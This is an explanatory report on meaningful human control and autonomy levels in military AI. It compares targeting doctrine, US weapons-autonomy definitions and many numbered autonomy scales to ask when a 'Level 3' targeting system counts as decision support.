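# Meaningful human control and autonomy levels in military AI, and when a Level 3 system counts as decision support

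## What can a military AI system do without a human?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a decision to use force remain with people who have enough understanding, time, authority and responsibility to make it. Diplomats, lawyers, officers and engineers argue about it because software now does much of the work that leads up to an attack. It can pick vehicles out of drone video, sort them by type, rank them by importance, propose a weapon for each and, in some systems, carry out the strike. Militaries and manufacturers describe how much of this a system may do alone by giving it a level of autonomy on a scale that divides tasks between human and machine. Several such scales exist, and "Level 3" can mean different things on different scales. Armed forces have written out the tasks themselves in detail, so these are easier to define than the levels.

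### A convoy in the targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing targets, ranking them and deciding what to do about each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US armed services, divides this work into six phases. A commander first sets objectives and guidance, including priorities, the criteria for identifying a target and who may approve a strike. Staff then study the enemy's forces and infrastructure to find possible targets, and compare the weapons and other means available. They bring a draft target list to the commander, who approves, rejects or changes it. Units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, which opens the way to more use of AI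 in designating targets.

The fifth phase contains a faster sequence that soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains how it works for targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. Suppose a surveillance drone films eight trucks on a road nobody expected to be in use.

The find step consists of detecting the trucks. Software can do this alone, since a model trained on aerial video can mark vehicles frame by frame for longer than any analyst can stay alert. The result is only an "emerging target". Staff may discard it, add it to a no-strike list, pass it to the slower planning process or keep looking.

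Fixing the convoy means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether the vehicles are friendly, hostile or neutral, what type they are, and, where possible, what they intend to do. An image classifier is best suited to identifying the type. Allegiance is harder to determine when the army and civilian companies drive the same model of truck, and intent has to be inferred from route and behaviour. Staff also estimate how long the convoy will stay exposed, which in practice determines how long anyone has to think.

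Tracking keeps the sensors on the trucks. Software does this well until a tunnel or cloud breaks the track. Then the fix step, and perhaps the find step, has to start again.

The main decision comes in the target step. Staff check that a strike would serve the commander's objectives, that the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and that the convoy isn't on a protected list. They estimate the damage to anything nearby, match weapons to the target and draw up options, and someone with authority approves one. Software can do parts of this too, such as ranking the convoy against other targets or recommending an aircraft and a munition. Ranking requires judgment. Under Air Force doctrine, a target's importance depends on what it allows the enemy to do and on what the commander wants to achieve, and the video shows neither. A program that ranks the convoy third out of forty has applied somebody's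 weights to those factors, even if the officer reading the list doesn't know what the weights were.

In the engage step, the weapon's operator has to receive and understand the order before the weapon strikes. In the assess step, sensors record the damage and staff decide whether to recommend another attack.

This targeting sequence sets no minimum number of people or minutes. When the aircraft that spots a target also carries missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect finding and fixing the target to happen almost at once and the approval process to shrink. A single aircraft may carry out every step. The manual already described this short path from detection to attack in 2018, with people involved along the way. Software that could detect, identify and choose targets and fire on them would follow the same path without those people.

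The legal checks in the target step come from international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate over military AI.

- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
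- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to break the other two rules.

Distinction forbids the strike if the eight trucks carry flour to a town's bakeries. If they carry shells through a crowded market, proportionality may forbid it, and precautions may require the attacker to wait until they have left the market. States do not fully agree on how to treat doubt about whether a target is civilian. The United States recorded a reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine against presuming that an object normally in civilian use is civilian, arguing that this might demand more certainty than combat allows. How certain a classification must be before anyone acts on it is therefore partly an unsettled legal question.

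### Three kinds of system

Much of the debate borrows its definitions from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and engaging it means applying force to it. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

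The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise the ones already selected, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. A munition that flies out and hits eight trucks an operator has marked on a screen is semi-autonomous. The same munition is autonomous if a commander sends it into a valley to destroy any truck of a certain model, because a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and not a type of vehicle. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, calls this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

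Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* examines a hard case that the clarification leaves open. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt them individually, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. A convoy whose trucks turn off at different junctions poses the same problem.

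Classification depends on how people use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, so the drone is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, says a human operator carries out its strikes. But a 2021 UN report on Libya described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The maker disputes this, and wreckage alone is unlikely to show which account is right.

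A decision-support system, by contrast, supplies information, options or recommendations on which a human decides and acts. The Department of Defense does not define the term in the directive, which excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, the directive does not cover the program that ranks the convoy from a server at headquarters, but it does cover similar ranking code inside a missile.

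*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects to defining weapon systems by hardware alone. It argues that the decision to strike is moving into the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, and that this software should therefore count as a weapon system too. The proposal's scope is not quite clear. Its formal definition covers any agent able to select and engage targets without an operator, which would exclude a headquarters program that only recommends. Its looser description covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include that program.

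US officials say that people make the lethal decisions. Schogol (2026) reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that commanders hold this view, and ABC 17 News quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". ABC 17 News also reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain AI may be used. Hegseth's statement can be true of every strike that a person approves, but it doesn't show how much of the choice the software had already made.

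### Automation, autonomy and flying alone

Engineers often use "automation" for a machine that runs a fixed procedure when a known condition arises, and "autonomy" for one that works out its own actions toward a goal in unscripted circumstances. The distinction is blurred, and the American definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on it. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to an automatic mode in which it engages them by itself. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts it among existing autonomous weapons. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies as well. Mines, which explode with no human decision at the moment of attack, would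 also be covered if the Pentagon's directive did not exclude them by name. A language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting officer is not an autonomous weapon, even though it is far more capable than the Phalanx.

Autonomy in one function also implies little about autonomy in another. The US Air Force is pursuing "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that largely fly themselves while a pilot flying with them oversees any use of force. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact without further help. CSIS describes navigation aids and automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, yet a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who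 decides whether to engage.

It is less certain whether anyone has put the whole chain into one attack drone. Just Security, drawing on Ukrainian intelligence, describes Russia's V2U as a munition that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says in the same passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, so the two accounts may differ mainly over what "end-to-end" means. Weapons that select and engage targets with distinctive signatures, such as missiles or radars, have existed for decades. There is much less public evidence of a machine that finds something as ambiguous as trucks on a road, decides that they are hostile and attacks them.

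### In, on and out of the loop

A popular shorthand places the human in, on or out of a decision loop. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop can supervise the system and stop it, and with the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. In the convoy case, the first officer has to press a button before the munition attacks, the second watches it begin its attack and can call it off, and the third launched it an hour ago and has no link to it. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

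Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop this vocabulary. He argues that it falsely implies continuous human oversight of each weapon in action, which even conventional weapons do not have. His example is a future air-to-air missile with an AI seeker. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and it then searches for a target and nobody can stop it from hitting that target. He thinks this involves the same kind of human judgment as launching today's AIM-120, a missile long in service, and differs only in having a smarter seeker.

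He is right about duration, since nobody steers a bullet after firing it either. But the smarter seeker may obscure a change in who selects the target. The Pentagon's definitions distinguish a missile fired at a particular aircraft the pilot has picked out from one that itself selects whatever matches its model of an enemy aircraft. Terms like "in the loop" are misleading when they suggest that someone is watching throughout, but they are still useful for asking who chose the target, as long as the speaker specifies which step they mean.

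There is confusion even within the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in 2026 that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop. Horowitz had written a year earlier that the directive does not contain those words and that the omission was deliberate. The Department of Defense requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and on Horowitz's reading an informed decision before launch can meet that standard. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the US government promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

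### Why campaigners asked for human control

The United States issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. In 2013 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, agreed to hold expert talks on them, and a group of governmental experts took over the work from 2016. Campaigners pressed for more, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about such weapons. The scattered tank formation illustrates the accountability concern. If the swarm breaks the law while hunting single tanks, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is accountable.

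Campaigners, including the civil-society coalition Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to protect. It focuses on what must be left to people rather than on what machines can do, so states could in principle accept it without first agreeing on what counts as autonomous. American governments have consistently opposed it. According to Horowitz, they think it implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons in service receive, let alone unguided ones. They prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The UN aimed for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In mid-2026, Just Security reported that this goal had not been met, in large part because governments still disagreed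 about how to define the weapons. It also found the two standards equally ambiguous.

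## How are levels of autonomy defined, and what does Level 3 mean?

Engineers were numbering levels of autonomy decades before diplomats took up autonomous weapons. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied how people control remote machines, published a list of ten ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. Most later scales copy it or react against it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the list in its usual modern wording, which comes from a paper that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. In slightly plainer terms, it runs:

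1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out the full range of options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends a single option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
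7. The computer acts by itself and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts by itself and reports only on request.
9. The computer acts by itself and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Suppose a program has found forty possible targets. At Sheridan and Verplank's Level 3, it shows perhaps five of them to an officer, who picks one or none and orders any strike by the usual means. Approval gates, where the system cannot proceed without a person's consent, start at Level 5. Veto windows, where a person has a limited time to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead, start at Level 6. Level 3 is therefore a modest amount of autonomy, but it is not trivial, because the program has discarded thirty-five targets and an officer who sees only the other five cannot judge whether it discarded the right ones.

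Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a book for defence policymakers from NATO's transformation command, warn against reading the level numbers as quantities. Level 6 is not twice as autonomous as Level 3. They also point out that Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the choice, while Levels 5 to 9 concern how it is carried out. Real software can fit more than one level. A program that recommends one target but still displays the other thirty-nine fits Levels 2 and 4 about equally well. Sheridan himself said in 2000, as quoted by Shneiderman, that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

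### One system, several levels

The list has a larger gap, because most systems do more than one job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this by dividing the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and giving each its own level. Software that monitors drone video and sorts trucks by type would rank high on gathering and analysis. If it then gives an officer a shortlist of options, it ranks near the low end for choosing, and if a pilot has to fly the strike, it ranks at the bottom for carrying out. Someone who calls this system "Level 3" may be describing only the shortlist.

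A team led by Ryan Proud at NASA's Johnson Space Center built a fuller version in 2003, with eight levels for each of four functions. They took the functions from the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model of decision-making associated with the American officer John Boyd. Williams and Scharre reproduce the whole grid, on which Level 3 has four meanings:

- Observing: the computer collects and displays the data without filtering or ranking them, and the person monitors everything.
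- Orienting: the computer does most of the analysis and prediction, and the person interprets the results.
- Deciding: both rank the options, and the person's ranking prevails. At Level 4 the computer's ranking prevails.
- Acting: the computer carries out the decision once the person has approved it.

Eight levels in each of four functions allow 8⁴, or 4,096, different profiles. A profile describes a system far better than a single number does, but it is much harder to write into a rule. Williams and Scharre add that the result depends on how someone divides the functions. Two engineers will give the same software different profiles if one treats "identify the trucks" as observing and the other treats it as orienting.

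### Sharkey's levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the campaigning International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote a scale for just two functions, selecting a target and engaging it, and put it to the states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
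2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person has to approve the attack before it starts.
4. A program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Sharkey derived this list from the research that Sheridan and Verplank began, but his list is shorter, so the numbers differ. His Level 3 corresponds to their Level 5, and their Level 3, the shortlist, falls under his Level 2. Two officials could therefore agree to hold a targeting system "at Level 3" while one pictures an officer comparing five convoys and the other pictures an officer looking at one convoy and an "approve" button. A person consents in both cases, but choosing from the shortlist requires some comparison, while the officer with the button can say yes without considering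 any alternative.

Sharkey considers Level 1 ideal. He thinks Level 2 could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, although he distrusts ranked lists because people tend to choose whatever is at the top. He rejects the other three levels, including Level 3, which he thinks produces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He therefore disagrees with anyone who cites his scale to show that a Level 3 weapon is under proper human control.

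Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use nearly the same five levels differently, as part of proposed "if-then" legal rules. The "if" part covers conditions such as where a weapon will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part sets the level of human control the law would require for that use. Such a rule might require Level 2 for an attack near a town and allow Level 4 for a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles. In their softer version of Level 4, a supervisor can override the program and abort the attack, and they mention no time limit. A level in these rules is a condition on using a weapon, so the same weapon can have different levels for different uses.

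### Military scales for vehicles

Armed forces and their suppliers wrote most of their own scales for uncrewed vehicles. According to Williams and Scharre, defence leaders and designers wanted to track whether technology programmes were meeting their goals for greater autonomy. The levels therefore tend to rise with the difficulty of what the vehicle can handle, and many of them have little to do with who decides to fire.

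The best-known American example is the scale that Bruce Clough developed for the US Air Force's drones, which runs from 0 (remote piloting) to 10 (full autonomy). A drone at Clough's Level 3 receives a plan from outside and carries it out. It diagnoses its own faults as they occur, compensates for most control failures, and returns home if it can no longer do the job. An unarmed survey drone could meet that description. Rules of engagement first appear at Level 4, and the choice of "targets of opportunity" first appears at Level 8, where Clough's example mission is hunting for Scud missiles. A higher level isn't always more dangerous. Williams and Scharre observe that a drone wholly dependent on its remote pilot cannot save itself if the link fails, and that a Level 7 drone, which predicts where forces will be, might attack friendly troops because it predicted wrongly.

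The academic book *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) uses the phrase "Autonomy level 3-5" in its summary of Clough's scale. The exact phrase "Autonomy Level 3" appears to be rare in official military documents, and it has no standard military meaning that a reader could apply when it appears in a contract or a news report.

Other services numbered the levels differently. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research has six levels. Its Level 3, "human delegated", covers limited functions such as automatic flight or engine controls that a person must switch on and off, so an ordinary autopilot would qualify. The British PACT scheme (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), designed for fighter cockpits, is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At its Level 3, "in support", the computer advises the pilot and acts if the pilot authorises it.

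A group of American government agencies and contractors tried to replace the single scale of autonomy with a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). They decided to build it at a workshop in July 2003, and Huang (2004) edited its terminology. ALFUS scores a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. Assessors score each sub-task on all three, weight and average the scores, and combine the results upwards to the whole mission. Averaging can hide how much a system depends on people. With equal weights, a drone that scores 2 for mission, 2 for environment and 8 for independence averages 4, and so does one that scores 5, 5 and 2, although the first hardly needs anyone and the second needs a person most of the time. ALFUS had some influence in NATO circles, where JAPCC's *Platform Autonomy* used it to explain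 how a mission's complexity determines the autonomy a vehicle needs. NIST's *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010), the project's page at the US standards agency, now carries a notice that the agency no longer updates it.

NATO's industrial advisers proposed four levels in 2004: remote control, fixed automation, autonomy without learning, and autonomy with learning. A Level 3 system on their scale pursues a goal by fixed rules. They judged that nearly all drones of the time were at Level 1 or 2. NATO probably has no common scale today. Its Autonomy Implementation Plan lists a "shared understanding and characterisation" of autonomous systems among its intended outcomes, along with the ability to manage different levels of autonomy, which suggests that the allies had not yet agreed on a scale.

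NATO's STANAG 4586 has a Level 3, but its levels describe how much control a crew has over a drone. EMSOPEDIA describes them as five levels of teamwork between a drone and a crewed aircraft. At the lowest, a helicopter crew receives the drone's video indirectly. FAS's *Levels of UAV Access/Control*, a briefing slide with a matching set of levels, puts control of the drone's payload, such as its camera, at Level 3, its flight path at Level 4, and launch and recovery at Level 5. The human crew gains control as the number rises, which is the reverse of an autonomy scale.

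Some short scales reach full autonomy by Level 3. Dresp-Langley (2021), in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, gives three levels for AI in weapons: human-controlled, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous, the last with no human control over any step. She takes the classification from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, whose *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) credits its typology of how humans command weapons to Human Rights Watch. Dresp-Langley's version mislabels the levels, using "on the loop" where a person controls every step and "in the loop" where a person controls only some, roughly the reverse of normal usage. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues describe another three-level scale, by Sandor Veres and co-authors, on which a Level 3 vehicle receives goals from its operator and makes its own decisions about the mission.

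A more recent military proposal, which does not represent government policy, falls between these extremes. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, sets out five levels for AI in command. At Level 1, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and at Level 2 it ranks options and shapes courses of action. At Level 3, "supervisory autonomy", it starts to act, carrying out constrained tasks and adjusting them within set limits while a person oversees it and can intervene. Annett and Giordano expect people in that role to drift into passive monitoring, so they want fixed points at which a person has to step in and review.

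### Scales for AI agents

Developers of general-purpose AI also use numbered autonomy levels, which are relevant here because armed forces now use language models for intelligence and planning. These scales usually apply to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of the term and treat autonomy as one of five separate dimensions, alongside others such as learning and goal-directed behaviour.

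*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, describes the AI as a tool at Level 1, a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3, where person and machine work together on roughly equal terms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its levels after the user's role instead. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. "Collaborator" is therefore Level 3 on the first scale but Level 2 on the second, and "consultant" refers to the AI on the first scale but the user on the second.

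Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At Level 3, the agent drafts a research plan and revises it after the user comments. It then does the work itself, asking the user which areas to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. At Level 4, the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential step. At Level 5, the user can read the logs and activate an emergency switch.

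A targeting staff could use a Level 3 agent of this kind to compile a file on the convoy. The agent would choose which databases to search, which reports to trust and which leads to drop, and would occasionally ask an analyst for guidance. It would have no weapon and no part in the strike, but it would decide much of what the approving officer reads. Sharkey's scale has no level for this because the scale starts when a program lists or selects a target.

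### What a system can do and what it may do

Scales that measure a system's ability can rate it very differently from scales that measure its freedom to act. Clough, quoted by MahmoudZadeh and colleagues, remarked that bacteria are stupid but quite autonomous, while his three-year-old daughter was very smart and not autonomous at all. Feng and colleagues' main argument is that ability and autonomy are separate. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action while a weak one runs unattended on a narrow task. They also separate both from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it works all day without supervision.

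They propose "autonomy certificates" to make such decisions enforceable. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for it with those tools in that environment, and a change to any of these would require renewal. The test they suggest starts with no human help and adds more in each round until the agent passes some threshold of success. This test alone cannot distinguish a capable agent that has to stop for approval from one that isn't good enough, because both fail the unassisted round.

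Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, avoid the problem by using two scales. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for business software, but the distinction carries over. Their capability levels, C1 to C5, describe what an agent can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. Their allowed levels, A1 to A5, describe what the organisation lets it do:

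- A1: it performs a small task when a person calls on it.
- A2: it offers analysis and recommendations, and people carry out every action. The authors label this "decision support".
- A3: it carries out multi-step work under supervision.
- A4: it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- A5: it makes and executes decisions under a policy that people have set beforehand.

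A reviewer begins with the capability level, which sets the highest level the organisation could allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the reviewer moves down until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the organisation should not deploy the system in that form. Zheng and colleagues report applying this method to a data-engineering agent in their own company. They rated the agent as highly capable but deliberately held it at a lower allowed level. This is an autonomy cap in the sense that matters for weapons, because it limits what a system may do alone, regardless of what it is able to do.

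Their A3 level needs care in a military setting. An action at that level must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. They count an AI's change to stored computer code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A missile strike is clearly irreversible too. A military A3 rule borrowed from business would therefore have to drop the option of acting first and undoing it later, or it would permit much more than it appears to.

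In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should change while the system runs. The person or body in charge sets a maximum level of authority, and the agent's current authority within that limit depends on whether the evidence that justified it still applies. Shajari's example is a trading agent that people tested in calm markets. When markets turn violent, those tests are no longer much evidence of how the agent will behave, even though the agent has not changed. Its authority might then shrink to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. The system also checks each action again just before it takes effect, so it rejects an order that was valid when queued if the agent's authority has since changed. Shajari tested this in a simulated trading system and does not claim that it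 would prevent harm elsewhere.

The mathematics in Shajari's scheme also helps to explain why single numbers work so badly as measures of autonomy. The scheme counts one grant of authority as no greater than another only if the second allows everything the first does. Many pairs of grants cannot be ranked this way. For example, one drone may have permission to track any vehicle in a province but attack none, while another may attack radars, but only inside one square kilometre. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave pairs unranked a partial order. A ladder of levels has to place one drone above the other anyway, and whoever designs the ladder chooses which.

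### Level 3 on each scale

| Scale | What the system does at Level 3 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| Proud's team, "acting" column (1 to 8) | Carries out a decision after approval | Approves |
| PACT (0 to 5) | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises |
| Sharkey (1 to 5) | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
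| Amoroso and Tamburrini (1 to 5) | Selects a target | Must approve, where the law sets this level for the use |
| US Navy research office (1 to 6) | Runs limited functions such as flight controls | Switches them on and off |
| Clough, US Air Force (0 to 10) | Follows a plan and copes with its own faults | Assigns the plan |
| ALFUS | No fixed behaviour, since the level is a combined score | Varies |
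| NATO industrial advisers (1 to 4) | Pursues a goal by fixed rules, without learning | Has no continual role |
| STANAG 4586 (1 to 5) | Lets a crewed aircraft use its payload | Controls the payload |
| Veres and co-authors (1 to 3) | Makes the mission decisions | Sets the goals |
| Dresp-Langley (1 to 3) | Acts with full autonomy | Has no control over any step |
| Annett and Giordano (1 to 5) | Carries out constrained tasks within limits | Oversees and can intervene |
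| *Levels of AGI* (0 to 5) | Collaborates | Works alongside it |
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | Plans and acts over long periods | Gives feedback and direction |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed levels (A1 to A5) | Carries out multi-step work | Supervises, and approves some or all actions |

These scales can usefully be compared by where they place the approval gate, the point at which a human must approve an action before the system takes it. Sheridan and Verplank put it at Level 5 and Sharkey at Level 3, while Feng and colleagues call the user an "approver" at Level 4. The highest level at which a system only recommends is Level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, but Level 2 on both Annett and Giordano's scale and that of Zheng and colleagues, so a Level 3 system on those two newer scales has already begun to act.

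### Are levels worth keeping?

In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many of the studies the department had funded on levels and found them of little help to designers. The task force, as quoted by MahmoudZadeh and colleagues, argued that levels direct attention to the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operator work together. It added that levels imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that a vehicle can stay at one grade for a whole mission. It also found that programme managers who used levels as a roadmap had ended up with machines that performed specific functions but lacked overall resilience.

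Williams and Scharre report that the task force concluded a system can be at several levels at once, as when a drone flies itself but waits for an officer's order to fire. They write that the task force proposed replacing the levels with a record, written by designers, of which mental tasks belong to the computer and which to people at each rank of command, how that division changes during the mission, and what trade-offs the design makes.

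War on the Rocks offers a simpler explanation for the task force's decision, which is that different writers' levels "rarely agree". The table supports this, but the disagreement is the lesser problem. Even if governments agreed on a single scale, the task force's objections to using it as a development plan would still stand.

Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both, as in a modern camera that sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot. He allows exceptions, including defensive weapons that have to react before anyone could intervene. His argument works well against a single label for an entire system, since better image recognition can leave an officer better informed and just as free to refuse. It is weaker when the label covers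 only the decision to attack, because a program either needs someone's consent or it doesn't, and removing that requirement reduces the person's control.

Defenders of levels mostly value them for purposes other than design. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* argues that a clear classification sets expectations for the people who test, license and assign liability for a machine. Williams and Scharre, who list plenty of faults, accept that simple scales give policymakers a reasonable grasp of the subject and fit easily into regulations. None of this really contradicts the task force, since levels can be useful as rules even if they give engineers little help with design. Levels seem most defensible as permissions, provided that they name the function and the circumstances. Sharkey's "Level 3" names neither by itself, but it can serve as shorthand for a rule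 that names both, such as "The program may propose vehicles in this valley, and an officer must approve each attack."

The case for using levels to compare systems is weaker. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, notes that some researchers consider discrete levels meaningless or even dangerous, but sides with those who say people need them to compare two systems and to know what each can do without direction. He concedes that existing measures depend on a system's goals and design, which an outsider would not know about an unfamiliar drone. He proposes recording the system's actions as a sequence, comparing them with a table of what a human operator would do, and computing the "edit distance", the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger distance means a higher level, on a scale from 1 to 5.

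Pittman's framework is theoretical, and he reports no test of it. Oddly, a machine that drove exactly as a person does would receive the lowest rating. He also acknowledges that observation can establish only a minimum level. An army that sees an enemy drone wait for its operator before every attack cannot tell whether the drone is unable to attack alone or has been set not to, and that setting can change quickly.

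## Why is a system capped at Level 3 treated as decision support?

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a Level 3 system cuts the options down to a few and a person does the rest. The usual argument that a targeting program held at that level is not an autonomous weapon runs as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.
2. The capped program stops once it has presented its options.
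3. A person makes the choice that leads to force.
4. The program therefore supports a decision.

The argument works for many real programs, but every step assumes something that the number 3 does not guarantee.

### Testing the steps

The word "select" is the weak spot in the Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked whether it means "detect" or "select". Officially, selecting a target means identifying it for engagement. A program that narrows forty vehicles to five likely targets has arguably done part of that job, which makes it harder to claim that the program selects nothing. But an autonomous weapon must also engage a target without further input from an operator, and the capped program falls outside the definition mainly because it cannot attack.

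A system that falls outside that definition isn't necessarily decision support. To count as decision support, a program has to supply information or options that a person then acts on. A homing missile that a crew fires at a particular ship is a semi-autonomous weapon under American policy, but it doesn't support a decision.

A program may "stop" because it cannot go further or because it is set not to. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe two modes of the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself. They conclude that a system's configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command can determine which category it belongs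 to. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, criticises the American definitions because many existing weapons fit more than one of them, depending on the operating mode.

The Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the senior approval that autonomous weapons generally need only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. There are some other exceptions, mostly for defensive weapons. By the same reasoning, a system should count as decision support only if it has no setting above Level 3 that a unit could switch on, even if the unit currently runs it at Level 3.

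The person's choice also depends on earlier work, since an officer who sees only a shortlist cannot judge what the program left out. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers may have to choose the types of target long before anyone deploys the system. The officer still makes a choice, but only among options that others have set. If a system "supports a decision", we can infer that force requires a human act, but we can infer little about how well informed that act is.

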